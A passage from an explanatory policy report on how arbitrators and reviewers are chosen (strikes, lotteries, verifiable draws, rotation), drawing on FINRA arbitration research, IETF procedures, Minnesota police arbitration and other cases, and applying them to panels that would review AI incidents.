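Egan and colleagues measured an arbitrator's leaning by calculating each award as a share of the amount the investor had claimed. They then adjusted for the type of allegation, the financial product, the adviser's past misconduct, the place and the year. They counted arbitrators who awarded less than others in similar cases as industry-friendly. Because this measure only compares arbitrators with one another, it can't show whether arbitrators as a group award too little.

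Case features explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55%. The increase overstates the arbitrators' importance, because many of them decided only a few cases, and chance differences in so few awards can look like a leaning. When Egan and colleagues assigned arbitrators to cases at random as a check, the figure still reached 37%. The 18-point difference between 37% and 55% is a better guide to how much the arbitrator matters.

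After a further correction for chance, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to industry than average still awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim. On the median claim of $240,000, the investor would receive $33,600 less.

### How firms get friendlier arbitrators

For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues also had the lists of names that the parties received. A computer had drawn these lists at random, so industry-friendly arbitrators were no more likely than others to appear on them. Yet arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average ones, which should not have happened if both sides struck equally well. That figure comes from arbitrators with at least five awards, whose leanings are easier to measure. When the sample included all arbitrators, the link was weaker and only marginally significant.

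Egan and colleagues did not see which arbitrators each side struck, so they had to infer that the firms were better informed. Both sides may instead have preferred certain arbitrators for their skill, and these happened to give lower awards, but two findings count against this explanation. First, investors who hired a member of the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose lawyers specialise in these cases, got arbitrators whose typical awards were about eight percentage points higher than those of arbitrators in cases where the investor had no lawyer. Hiring a lawyer from outside PIABA made no measurable difference. Second, the firms' advantage fell by more than half when the 2007 reform limited strikes.

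There is less evidence that firms learn from their own cases. Firms with above-median experience got slightly friendlier arbitrators, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Brokerage firms also reportedly keep internal "strike lists" that rank arbitrators, though Egan and colleagues call the evidence for these lists anecdotal.

Investors could do the same research, because FINRA sends them a report identifying each candidate's earlier cases and publishes the awards. But an investor would have to study dozens of arbitrators for a single dispute, while a firm can reuse its research in later disputes.

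### How competition shifts the pool

Arbitrators know that firms strike well and investors strike badly, and FINRA pays them only for cases they hear. Egan and colleagues built a model of how an arbitrator might respond. It gives each arbitrator this expected payoff:

P(a) × (fee − θ × |a − b|)

Here b is the share of the claim that the arbitrator thinks fair, and a is the share she would award. P(a) is her chance of selection, and θ measures how much she dislikes departing from her view. The firm strikes the candidates who award the most, while the investor strikes at random, so an arbitrator can improve her chance of selection by awarding a little less than she thinks fair.

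If arbitrators cared only about money, they would all end up giving the lowest possible award. The firm would be sure to strike the arbitrator with the highest awards, so she would undercut the others, and they would then undercut her. A concern for fairness keeps most arbitrators' awards well above that minimum. Egan and colleagues estimate that an arbitrator would cut an award by one percentage point of the claim for an extra $100 of income.

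The average award in the data is 53% of the claim. According to the model, arbitrators would award 61% on average if the parties had no say in choosing them. Competition for cases lowers that figure by about 3.5 points by shifting the whole pool, and the firms' better strikes lower it by another 4.5. The eight-point difference is worth about $60,000 on an average claim of roughly $750,000.

An investor who hires an excellent lawyer can strike arbitrators as skilfully as the firm does, but still has to choose from a pool that leans towards industry. Arbitrators will change their behaviour only if many investors become well informed. Each investor who becomes informed helps the others slightly, but has no reason to pay for their benefit.

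The 61% is an estimate of what arbitrators would award if selection did not influence them, which is not necessarily the correct award. It depends partly on a rise of about five points in awards after the 2007 reform, but the financial crisis that began soon afterward may have changed the kinds of claims investors brought. Egan and colleagues also assume that investors know nothing about the candidates, although some hire specialists who do. The shift in the pool is therefore less certain than the finding that industry-friendly arbitrators get more cases.

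### Why more strikes and higher pay can backfire

Earlier research on disputes between unions and employers found that arbitrators made similar decisions. Both sides knew the candidates well, so an arbitrator who favoured either side risked being struck from the list. Competition for cases then pushes arbitrators towards the middle. If only one side knows the candidates well, arbitrators may still make similar decisions, but in that side's favour.

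Egan and colleagues used their model to estimate how various changes would affect uninformed investors. In their baseline, each side can strike four names from a list of ten.

| Change | Effect on the average award, in percentage points of the claim |
|---|---|
| Six strikes instead of four | −6 |
| Fifteen names instead of ten | +3.7 |
| Both, as FINRA did for its public list in 2017 | −0.7 |
| Double the arbitrators' fee | −6 |
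| Cut the fee by a quarter | About +1 |
| Arbitrators no longer care about future cases | About +1 |
| No say for the parties | About +8 |

Higher fees would encourage arbitrators to put their biases aside, as supporters expected, if both sides could recognise and strike biased arbitrators. But if only the firm can, a higher fee gives arbitrators more reason to please the firm. Doubling the fee would cost investors about $45,000 each on average. Extra strikes also depend on recognising bias. They let an informed investor remove the most hostile arbitrators, but an uninformed investor would mostly be guessing whom to strike.

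One argument for strikes is that they make awards more predictable. Egan and colleagues estimate that the current system reduces the standard deviation of awards by 24% compared with random assignment, mostly by preventing high awards. With random assignment, the award that only one case in ten exceeds would rise from 73% to 89% of the claim. The award that nine in ten exceed would rise only from 32% to 33%, so strikes give a cautious investor little protection.

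### Reviewers who try to look balanced

Informing both parties creates a different problem if they know only how often each side won before an arbitrator. Klement and Neeman (2012), in *Does Information about Arbitrators’ Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, give the example of an arbitrator in employment disputes. If he decides too often for employers, employees will assume he is prejudiced and strike him. So he has a reason to decide some cases against employers even when he knows they are right.

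In the model, every case has a correct answer and each arbitrator hears at most two cases. Some arbitrators always favour one side. The others can see the correct answer and want to give it, but they also want to be chosen again. The parties receive three names, and each may strike one.

Suppose a reviewer of AI incidents is in this position, and people suspect her of favouring developers. The evidence in her first case clears the developer. If she says so, she has a 20% chance of getting a second case. If she wrongly blames the developer, people will conclude that she is unbiased, and her chance rises to 50%. The satisfaction of deciding a case correctly is worth 1 to her, and each appointment is worth f. By blaming the developer, she gives up 1 now and raises her chance of gaining f + 1 later by 0.3. If f is 1, the expected gain is 0.6, which is less than the 1 she gives up, so she decides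 honestly. If f is 4, the expected gain is 1.5, so she blames the developer.

The same incentive could affect a longer series of cases. Suppose the reviewer investigates four incidents that were all the developer's fault. She blames the developer in the first and third but calls the second and fourth unforeseeable. Two of her reports are wrong, but she has made two findings for each side, so neither side has an obvious reason to strike her. An honest colleague with the same cases would have found against the developer four times, and developers would strike him.

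Klement and Neeman therefore doubt that a balanced record proves an arbitrator impartial. A balanced record would be an especially poor test for AI incident panels if developers are at fault in most of the incidents serious enough to need one.

They also find that strikes lead to more accurate decisions than a random draw if some candidates favour one side and some the other, provided past decisions stay secret. Publishing past decisions improves accuracy further when appointments are worth little to arbitrators, but can reduce it when appointments are worth a lot.

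A random draw can do better than strikes when every suspected bias runs the same way and most of the pool is suspect. Suppose three candidates have a 10%, 80% and 90% chance of being biased towards developers. The developer strikes the first and the other party strikes the third, which leaves the candidate with an 80% chance of bias. A random draw from all three would give an average chance of 60%. But if the chances were 10%, 20% and 90%, strikes would leave the 20% candidate and a random draw would average 40%.

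Something like this may have happened in disputes over internet domain names, where the trademark holder who complains chooses which organisation will provide the arbitrators. Klement and Neeman cite a 2002 study by Michael Geist, who found that complainants won just over 83% of cases before a single arbitrator, whom the organisation picked, and 60% before panels of three, where each side had a say. The organisations had a reason to please complainants, who brought them business. However, domain owners with strong defences may also have been more likely to ask for three arbitrators.

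### Which remedies would work

The evidence is strongest for reducing the number of strikes, because the 2007 reform tested this on real cases. But extreme candidates would survive more often in disputes where both parties are well informed. A longer list also helps, but AI panels may not have enough specialists for one, since a list of fifteen names would take up half of a pool of thirty.

Giving the weaker party better information could help without taking strikes from anyone. A harmed company could hire an adviser who follows the reviewers' work, as investors hire PIABA lawyers. Paying that adviser from a common fund would address the problem that when one party pays for information, others benefit without paying.

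It also matters what the published records show. Klement and Neeman conclude that information would be clearly beneficial if it showed how accurate past decisions were. AI panels could come closer to showing this than most arbitrators by publishing their reasons and as much of the agent's logs as confidentiality allows. Other specialists could then check whether the finding followed from the evidence, which they can't do with only a tally of wins and losses.

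Parties can also use past decisions to support challenges for cause. PIABA (2026) complained in January that FINRA had repeatedly removed arbitrators solely because they had issued an award in an earlier case. PIABA represents investors' lawyers, so it has an interest in the matter. But if a past finding is enough to remove someone for cause, a repeat party effectively gets more strikes than the rules intend. An AI panel's rules should state that an earlier finding against a developer is not evidence of bias.

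Pay that does not depend on selection would remove the reason to compete for cases. Egan and colleagues suggest a flat wage with weaker rewards for each appointment. This might achieve little on its own, since awards in their model rise by only about one point when arbitrators stop caring about future cases. That is probably because arbitrators who follow their own views differ more from each other, which makes the firm's strikes more effective.

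AI reviewers may also care less about money than about future access to developers' systems. Concern about that access influenced the Hugging Face review even though OpenAI paid no fee. Another drawback of low pay, according to Klement and Neeman, is that it weakens a biased arbitrator's incentive to behave impartially.

Neither study tested fixed terms. In Klement and Neeman's model, unbiased arbitrators always decide their last case correctly because they have no later selection to worry about. A single non-renewable term might have a similar effect near its end. Before that, the reviewer would still compete for cases if the parties could strike her from each one. A fixed term would therefore work best if the reviewer received a salary and someone neutral assigned the cases. It would also need a limit on working for developers afterwards, or the reviewer might try to please a future employer.

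The brokerage industry usually objects that a system friendlier to investors would attract frivolous claims. Egan and colleagues estimate that under the current system an investor with a weak case can expect to win only about $2,150, before the costs of bringing the case. They also find that selection rules that favour industry discourage people with good cases.

Under FINRA's August 2026 proposal, parties who run out of names would usually get a new random list to strike and rank, instead of having to accept a random appointment. FINRA argues that this would protect investors because they would be more likely to get arbitrators they chose. But if investors can't tell which arbitrators to choose, the research by Egan and colleagues suggests the change could hurt them, although it would affect few appointments.

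The parties seem to want this power. FINRA offered them a new list or a short list of replacements in 239 cases in the second half of 2025, and by March 2026 they had accepted in 140 and not replied in the other 99. FINRA doesn't let the parties strike arbitrators when a broker asks, outside any customer's case, to have a customer's complaint deleted from the broker's record. The customer may have little reason to take part, so there might be nobody to strike the arbitrators who grant such requests most readily. A computer instead picks three specially trained public arbitrators at random, and the broker can challenge them only for cause.

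## Choosing members by lot

When members are chosen by lot, the parties do not strike names. Neither side can remove a critic it fears, leave an unwanted name for the other side to strike, or delay the panel by not answering letters. A party that wants a favourable panel has to influence the pool, the draw or the people drawn.

### Athenian juries

Athens drew its jurors on the morning of the trial. The yearly pool was 6,000 men aged thirty or over, and an ordinary jury had 201, 401 or 501 members. Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* describes the procedure in the fourth century BC. Each juror had a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his district and one of ten letters. The letters split each tribe's jurors into ten sections of roughly equal size. On arrival, he dropped the ticket into the chest marked with his letter. A servant shook the chests, and a magistrate drew one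 ticket from each. The owner of that ticket hung up the rest of the tickets from his chest. The Athenians chose even this man by lot, because someone who did the job every day could have learned to tamper with the result.

The tickets went into the slots of a kleroterion, a stone slab with a tube fixed to it. The magistrate poured black and white dice into the tube and released them one at a time. Each die decided a whole row of tickets, whose owners served if it was white and went home if it was black. A further draw decided which court each man would sit in, so nobody could gather his friends in one courtroom.

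Drawing jurors on the morning of the trial made bribery harder in Athens. In the fifth century, when jurors probably stayed with one court all year, a general called Anytus was tried for losing the fort of Pylos and, according to Aristotle, escaped conviction by bribing the jury. With a morning draw, a briber who paid beforehand did not know who would sit. If all 6,000 men turned up for a jury of 501, he would have to pay about twelve for each one who got a seat, and any of them might report him. If he waited until after the draw, he had almost no time, because the jurors went straight to their court and voted the same day.

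A late draw would give an AI review less protection against bribery. If a panel works for six weeks, a briber has six weeks after the names come out, and he needs to win over only two of the three members. The draw would have to come with a ban on private contact between the panel and the parties.

### The odds in a small pool

A random draw of 501 jurors will nearly always resemble the pool, but a draw of three panel members often won't. Suppose a pool has 20 experts, six of whom have ties to the developer, such as a past job or a research grant. There are 1,140 possible panels of three. In 210 of these, exactly two members have ties, because the six make 15 pairs and each pair can sit with any of the other 14 experts. In another 20, all three have ties. So 230 of the 1,140 panels, or 20.2%, have a tied majority. For panels of five, 2,036 out of 15,504 do, or 13.1%.

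| Pool | Tied majority, panel of three | Tied majority, panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 experts, six tied | 20.2% | 13.1% |
| The same, after removing three of the tied experts for cause | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| The same, with at most one tied member per panel | 0% | 0% |
| 40 experts, six tied | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 40 experts, twelve tied | 20.9% | 14.9% |

Removal for cause works well even when the neutral official misses half the ties, although it also shrinks the pool.

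A limit on members with the same affiliation prevents a majority with ties to the developer, though 68% of three-member panels would still include one tied expert. But the limit covers only recorded ties. If two of the six tied experts work for the developer and the other four depend on its grants, a limit based on employers would exclude only one of the 15 possible pairs.

Enlarging the pool helps only if the experts added are more independent than those already in it. A pool of forty experts does slightly worse than a pool of twenty with the same proportion of ties. In a field where many specialists have worked for the leading developers, doubling the pool may achieve little.

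### A draw that outsiders can check

When an official draws names on an office computer, people have to trust her because they cannot watch the draw, as spectators in Athens could watch the dice fall. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, solved this problem. It needed to because each year it draws ten volunteers by lot to sit on a committee that nominates its leaders, and large technology companies care who those leaders are.

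The method comes from RFC 3797, *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004). The administrator publishes a numbered list of everyone in the pool, names public lotteries that have not yet taken place, and states exactly how their winning numbers will determine the selection. After the lotteries, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether it selects the same people.

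The administrator puts each lottery's numbers in ascending order and joins them into one line of text. She adds a counter to the text and runs the result through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a very large number with no visible pattern. She divides that number by the size of the pool, and the remainder plus one is the position of the first person selected. For the second person, she raises the counter by one, gets a new number and divides it by the size of the remaining pool.

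The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows all of this for a real draw with 168 volunteers. The numbers came from lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. Dividing the first hash by 168 left a remainder of 20, which selected the 21st name on the list, Luis Contreras of Telefónica.

A review panel would need less randomness than this. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three people from thirty, while one drawing of the American Powerball lottery has about 292 million possible results. Eastlake still recommends using three or four sources, but warns against ten, since any of them might be late or cancelled and leave the administrator to improvise. The last source to report should be a strong one, because someone with even slight influence over it could use the numbers already out to work out which value would give the committee they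 prefer. Eastlake also advises against share prices, because trading halts and company mergers have caused arguments about which figure to use.

The list must not change once the administrator has published it. Deleting a single name alters the number she divides by and can change every later selection. An administrator who already knew the winning numbers could test the effect of deleting each of twenty names, then find a reason to delete the one whose removal gave the panel she preferred. So the name of anyone found to be ineligible stays on the list, and the administrator skips that person if the draw selects them. Anyone who complains after the deadline about being left off has to wait for the next draw.

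In 2025, volunteers objected that some of the lotteries would take place while people could still dispute the list, which would have let them see how a change to the list affected the result. The chair postponed those lotteries until after that period, as IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) records. The next year's chair posted an updated choice of lotteries on 8 July, the day of the first drawing, according to IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), although the rules recommend at least a week's notice. The numbers were still unknown when the chair posted the update, and nobody challenged the result, but an AI developer's lawyers would probably have objected to such a late change.

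The IETF's 2020 rules, RFC 8713, allow at most two committee members with the same main affiliation. In 2026, five of the first 13 people drawn worked for companies in the Huawei group, including four of the first ten. The chair kept the first two, passed over the other three and continued down the list to reach ten people.

Applying the limit takes some judgement. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 volunteers, including 30 from Huawei under labels such as "Huawei", "Huawei Technologies France S.A.S.U." and "Huawei Tech Dusseldorf". An exact text match would treat these as separate employers. For AI reviewers, somebody would have to decide in advance whether a developer's main investor, or a charity its founders fund, counts as the same affiliation as the developer.

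The same kind of draw could supply the list for a struck panel. That would bring back partisan strikes, but nobody could have rigged the list.

### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on assigning professional reviewers at random comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes it. Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the same weakness, because the developer chooses and pays its evaluator.

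The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed several things at once. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. In back-checks, independent engineers visited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the audit readings matched the engineers' readings.

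Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

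Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where the plant no longer controlled their income and somebody might check their readings. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

But we can't tell from the experiment how much of this was due to random assignment, because every plant in the new system also got central payment and back-checks. Random assignment might have achieved little by itself. A plant that still paid its auditor could delay payment if the auditor was too strict, and auditors could save effort by inventing readings if nobody measured the pollution again. Back-checks might have produced most of the benefit even if plants had still chosen their own auditors. Comparing the two years doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the extra payment for accuracy either,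 because it began a year after the other changes, when auditors and plants had also had a year to get used to the new system.

An institution that wants the results from Gujarat should therefore copy every part of the reform. Payment from a common fund is easy to copy. Back-checks are harder because an incident happens only once, but in some cases a second team could reanalyse a random sample of the logs, without telling the panel which cases. For a disputed evaluation, the second team could repeat part of the test.

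### Putting a cap on each reviewer's chances

A plain lottery ignores how well each person suits the case, but matching people by suitability can be manipulated. Academic conferences use software to match thousands of papers with the most suitable reviewers, based partly on the reviewers' stated preferences, so a dishonest reviewer can state false preferences to get a friend's paper. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020), Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise. The organisers cap the probability that any reviewer receives any given paper. A program then finds the probabilities that give the best average match within that cap, and a lottery assigns the reviewers according to those probabilities.

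In a small example, two cases need one reviewer each, no reviewer can take both, and each person has a score for how well they suit each case.

| Reviewer | Case X | Case Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

The best match gives X to A and Y to B, for a total of 16. Anyone who knows the scores can predict this, so a developer that expects to be the subject of case X can start cultivating A months ahead. Now suppose nobody may have more than a 50% chance of getting a particular case. The best solution is to toss a coin. Heads gives the same match as before, and tails gives X to B and Y to C, for a total of 13. The average is 14.5, or 91% of the maximum, and the developer can no longer be sure who will get its case.

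The loss was similar with real data from past conferences, where Jecmen and colleagues found that a 50% cap kept over 90% of the best possible total match. A cap on individuals doesn't stop two colleagues from working together, so the researchers also consider limits on sending one paper to several reviewers from the same institution.

A conference can draw on hundreds or thousands of reviewers, but a small pool leaves much less room for a strict cap on each person's chance of selection, because the chances must add up to the number of seats. For a panel of three from a pool of thirty, a cap of 10% gives everyone the same chance, as in a plain lottery. A cap of 30% would let the official concentrate the draw on the ten people best suited to the case. This seems sensible for incidents that need unusual skills, provided that someone independent of the parties sets the scores, since whoever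 sets them can influence who is chosen.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews disputed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under the bylaws that Meta published in 2020, a panel has five members, drawn at random from the board. At least one must come from the region that the post mainly concerns, and the members can't all be of the same gender. Neither Meta nor the user who posted the material can strike anyone. The panel's draft decision goes to the whole board, and a majority has to approve it.

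Requiring the whole board to approve decisions reduces the damage from an unlucky draw, because three like-minded panel members can't issue a decision alone. An AI panel could use the same rule, but every member of the pool would then have to study the evidence well enough to vote on it. That would be slow, and developers would resist showing confidential logs to twenty people instead of three.

The board does not reveal who sat on which panel. This protects members from pressure and abuse, but prevents outsiders from checking whether the draw was random. A verifiable draw could solve this by using code numbers in place of names, if an outside auditor held the key. The lottery also can't correct for how the board itself was chosen. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped the company choose the other members. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a board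 member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

### How to get round a fair draw

The surest way to influence a lottery is to fill the pool with one's own volunteers. Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, calculates that an attacker facing 300 legitimate volunteers at the IETF would need 365 of its own for an even chance of taking six of the ten seats. The limit of two members per affiliation raises this to 771, divided among at least three cooperating organisations. An attack on that scale would be easy to notice, and Duke treats a sudden rush of unfamiliar volunteers as a warning sign.

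A pool of AI specialists would be much easier to pack. If four more people with ties to the developer joined the pool of 20, ten of the 24 would have ties, and the chance of a tied majority on a panel of three would rise from 20% to 37%. Nobody would find four new applicants suspicious. The defences are to have a neutral body admit members, to use a pool that closed before the incident, and to limit how many members can share an affiliation. It also helps if joining takes time. One way to qualify for the IETF's draw is to attend three of its last five meetings, which takes at least eight months.

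People can also refuse to serve, which can skew the panel even when the draw is fair. Suppose that seven of the 14 independent experts would decline a case against this developer, because they are busy or want access to its models later, while all six experts with ties would accept. The panel is then effectively drawn from 13 people, six of them with ties, and the chance that most of its members have ties more than doubles, to 44%.

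The best way to limit refusals is to require people joining the pool to agree to serve on a stated number of cases, and to excuse them later only for reasons such as illness or a conflict of interest. The pool's administrator should publish the number of refusals in each case. If many independent experts decline cases about the same company, that is worth knowing even when each has a good excuse.

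Someone may also decline a seat in order to choose who gets it. If the administrator has published the whole order of the draw, a person who declines knows exactly who will take the seat. This is probably a problem in a pool of thirty, where the experts know each other's views, though Eastlake (2024) notes that some people do not regard it as one. His 2024 draft, a revision of his method that expired without replacing the original, has the administrator reshuffle the remaining people before filling such a seat, using a secret number prepared before the first draw. The administrator could use the next week's lottery results instead of a secret number.

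An administrator who can secretly repeat the draw can get almost any panel. If each draw has a 20% chance of producing a panel on which most members have ties, five draws will produce at least one about two-thirds of the time. A verifiable draw prevents this because it takes place only once, on a publicly known date. Some repetition is legitimate, though, because a rule such as the Oversight Board's on gender will sometimes rule out the first result. The administrator should settle such conditions before the draw and give the reason each time one excludes someone. The IETF's *Nomcom 2020-2021* (2020), for example, names a volunteer from Cisco who came tenth in the draw but was excluded because two others from the company already had seats.

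### Courts that only seem to draw at random

Panels of three judges hear most cases in the US federal courts of appeals, and lawyers and scholars long assumed that the courts formed these panels at random. Chilton and Levy tested this in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2015). They compared several years of actual panels with random panels that a computer generated from the same judges. In some courts, the mix of judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents differed from the mix in the computer-generated panels by more than chance could easily explain.

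Chilton and Levy do not claim that anyone arranged panels to win cases. There are innocent explanations, such as judges asking for certain weeks off or a court wanting all its judges to sit with each other equally often. But a clerk who is allowed to move judges for these reasons could also do it to influence a case, and an outsider who sees only the finished calendar can't tell the difference. In 1963 Ben Cameron, a Fifth Circuit judge, publicly accused his chief judge of sending civil rights cases to panels with a sympathetic majority.

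The statistical test that Chilton and Levy used needs a large number of panels, and AI incidents serious enough for a panel may occur only a few times a year. Suppose that four of the first ten panels had a majority with ties to the developer, when fair draws from the pool of 20 would produce two on average. Luck alone would produce four or more about 12% of the time. Outsiders could not wait for enough cases to settle the question, so they need a way to check each draw when it happens and a public record of every exception.

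### When nobody drawn can do the work

The most obvious objection to lotteries, which the Greeks recognized, is that they can select unqualified people. Aristotle writes in the *Politics*, as quoted in an essay in La Vie des idées, that democracies fill offices by lot, except those that require experience and skill. Reviewing an AI incident requires both. If only four of the 20 experts can reconstruct what an agent did from its logs, a random panel of three has a 49% chance of including none of them.

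Filling one seat by lot from a separate list of those four solves this problem but may create another. Suppose three of the four learned to read such logs while working for the developer. Drawing one member from their list and two from the other 16 experts raises the chance that most members have ties to the developer, from 20% to 27%. A limit of one member with ties per panel would prevent this, but that member would then usually be the one who understands the evidence best.

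The panel could instead add a specialist as a non-voting adviser. The IETF's committee may add advisers, who take part in its discussions but do not vote on the candidates. This would let a panel consult people whose ties should keep them from voting. The members would still have to understand the evidence well enough to notice when the adviser was wrong, so the pool should admit only people with some technical competence.

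## Rotation and appointment without the parties' consent

Like a lottery, rotation and appointment by an outside authority take the choice of reviewers away from the parties. Under rotation, the next person on a fixed list takes the next case. An outside authority can appoint the panel in every case or only when the parties fail to agree. Minnesota is the clearest recent example of rotation. In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, the state stopped letting unions and employers choose who decides disputes over police discipline.

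### Six arbitrators in alphabetical order

When a Minnesota police department punishes an officer, the officer's union can take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. Before 2020 the two sides chose the arbitrator by alternating strikes. Some employment lawyers thought this pressured arbitrators to find for each side equally often so that neither would strike them next time, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Bill Would Repeal Law Enforcement Arbitration Selection Process Enacted in 2020*. Klement and Neeman's model predicts the same behaviour.

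Since September 2020, a Minnesota law, the *Peace Officer Grievance Arbitration Selection Procedure*, has covered hearings on written discipline and dismissals. The commissioner of the Bureau of Mediation Services, a state agency for labour disputes, appoints six arbitrators after consulting community and law enforcement groups. The bureau assigns them to cases in alphabetical order of surname. The parties may not take part in the choice, and a union can't bargain for a different procedure.

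The law also limits other ways a party could reward or punish an arbitrator. The commissioner sets the fees, and each arbitrator serves a three-year term. Nobody on the roster may hear any other kind of labour dispute. Without that ban, a union that disliked an award in a police case could strike the same arbitrator from a later case about pay.

Washington State adopted a similar system for cases heard from January 2022. Its Public Employment Relations Commission keeps a roster of 9 to 18 arbitrators and also assigns them alphabetically. The Association of Washington Cities (2021) supported the change because arbitrators who know they will get future cases whichever side wins can decide each one on its facts. *Police grievance arbitration bill signed into law* (Association of Washington Cities, 2021) notes that the state must also publish the decisions.

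Washington gives unions and employers more influence over who joins the roster. The Washington State Legislature's *Law enforcement arbitrator roster* rule requires applicants to have at least five letters of recommendation, including two from management representatives and two from union representatives. This keeps out anyone distrusted by an entire side, without letting a party remove a person from its own case. It may also keep out people who have made enemies by being strict.

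### What the old system produced

Over 20 years, more than 80 fired Minnesota officers took their cases to arbitration, and about half got their jobs back, according to a Star Tribune analysis published after George Floyd's death. The national figures are similar. *Police Arbitration* (Rushin, 2021) covers 624 awards from 2006 to 2020 in 28 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Arbitrators reduced or overturned the discipline in 52% of these cases and ordered departments to rehire the officer in 46% of dismissal cases. They cut suspensions by an average of 49%.

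In one of these cases, a Seattle officer had punched a handcuffed woman and fractured her eye socket. The arbitrator agreed that he had broken the rules on force but thought dismissal too severe, so she reduced the punishment to a 15-day suspension.

Rushin considers it possible that strikes led arbitrators to split the difference, but accepts that his data do not prove it. Many disputes settle before arbitration, and if those that remain are the ones both sides think they can win, honest arbitrators would find for each side about half the time. Some departments may also investigate badly or punish officers inconsistently. The average cut in suspensions is inconclusive too, because upholding half of them and cancelling the other half would produce almost the same figure as halving every one.

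Police officers do no better in arbitration than other workers. Befort reports in *The Arbitration of Police Misconduct Cases* that arbitrators upheld 52% of 1,432 dismissals in Minnesota workplaces of all kinds, and 53% of 92 police dismissals in a separate study. This comparison can't show whether letting the parties strike candidates biases arbitrators towards compromise, because the parties normally choose the arbitrator for all these workers, and any bias would probably affect cases involving bus drivers and nurses too.

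### What has happened since 2020

The early results pleased those who wanted stricter discipline. In March 2022 the Star Tribune's *For real police reform, look behind the scenes*, an opinion column by D.J. Tice, reported that arbitrators on the new roster had published only two awards, both in favour of the employer. Two of the arbitrators told Tice that many other cases were settling. One of them, the former county attorney Susan Gaertner, had made both awards, and had told him a year earlier, "We don't have to keep anybody happy." MPR News' *Change to state's police arbitration system yields some results* reported the same results, but its source was an interview with Tice, so it adds no independent evidence.

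A third officer had won outright, but the case did not appear in the published awards. In Minnesota, a disciplinary action stays confidential if the arbitrator reverses all of it (Fredrickson, 2022, *Should the Call for Systemic Change Start with Police Grievance Arbitration?*), so anyone who counts only published awards will miss the cases that officers won completely.

Law Enforcement Labor Services, a police union that opposes the law, later counted 43 cases filed from 2021 to 2024, of which arbitrators had decided eight.

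| Employer | Original punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State Patrol | Dismissal | Upheld |
| Becker County | Dismissal | Upheld |
| Mower County | Dismissal | Reduced to a six-month suspension |
| Anoka County | Two-day suspension | Upheld |
| Edina | Written reprimand | Upheld |
| St. Paul | Written reprimand | Upheld |
| Two confidential cases | Not public | Overturned |

Employers won five of the eight cases outright. If arbitrators had decided every case by coin toss, employers would have had a 36% chance of winning at least five. The dismissal figures are even less informative. One of the three officers whose dismissals are public got his job back. If both confidential cases were also dismissals, three of five officers would have been reinstated. The true share could therefore be anywhere from a third to 60%, a range that includes the old rate of about half.

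Even many more awards would be hard to interpret. Minnesota changed the selection method, the arbitrators, their training and their outside work all at once, while Floyd's murder changed what the public expected of police chiefs. Employers may also have brought stronger cases or settled weak ones. Some of the 35 cases without an award probably ended in settlements, which nobody has compared with those reached under the old system. The evidence shows that rotation can work as a procedure for several years, but not whether decisions became better or even stricter.

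Both sides have drawn firmer conclusions. At a hearing in March 2025 on HF 1375, a bill to repeal the law, Law Enforcement Labor Services and another police group testified that arbitrators had increasingly sided with employers. Scott Neal, the city manager of Edina, called the procedure a success. Twenty days before the hearing, in a case under the same procedure, the roster's arbitrator had upheld Edina's reprimand of a sergeant whom Law Enforcement Labor Services represented (Heisick, 2025, *Decision and Award*).

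The committee set the repeal bill aside without a vote, and the bill's history in track.mn's *Peace officer grievance arbitration selection procedure repealed* lists no later vote. A second bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4885* (2026), proposed keeping the rotation but deleting the ban on hearing other labour disputes. This change might attract more applicants, since 43 cases in four years leave each arbitrator with about two a year. But it would restore much of the old incentive, because an arbitrator who earned most of her income from other labour cases would again need unions and employers not to strike her name.

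### Knowing who comes next

Rotation prevents parties from striking anyone, but it also lets them predict who will take the next case. The Minnesota Bureau of Mediation Services' *Peace Officer Grievance Arbitration Roster* listed Brix, Gaertner, Giles, Heisick, Solarin and Swanson in February 2026. If Brix has just taken a case, Gaertner should get the next one unless she has a conflict of interest.

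A party with several disputes can exploit rotation. Suppose a union has one case about a reprimand and another about a dismissal. The next arbitrator on the list is strict and the one after her is lenient. The union can file the reprimand case first, which uses up the strict arbitrator's turn, and then file the dismissal case. Another party's case might arrive in between, but from 2021 to 2024 a new case came only about every five weeks.

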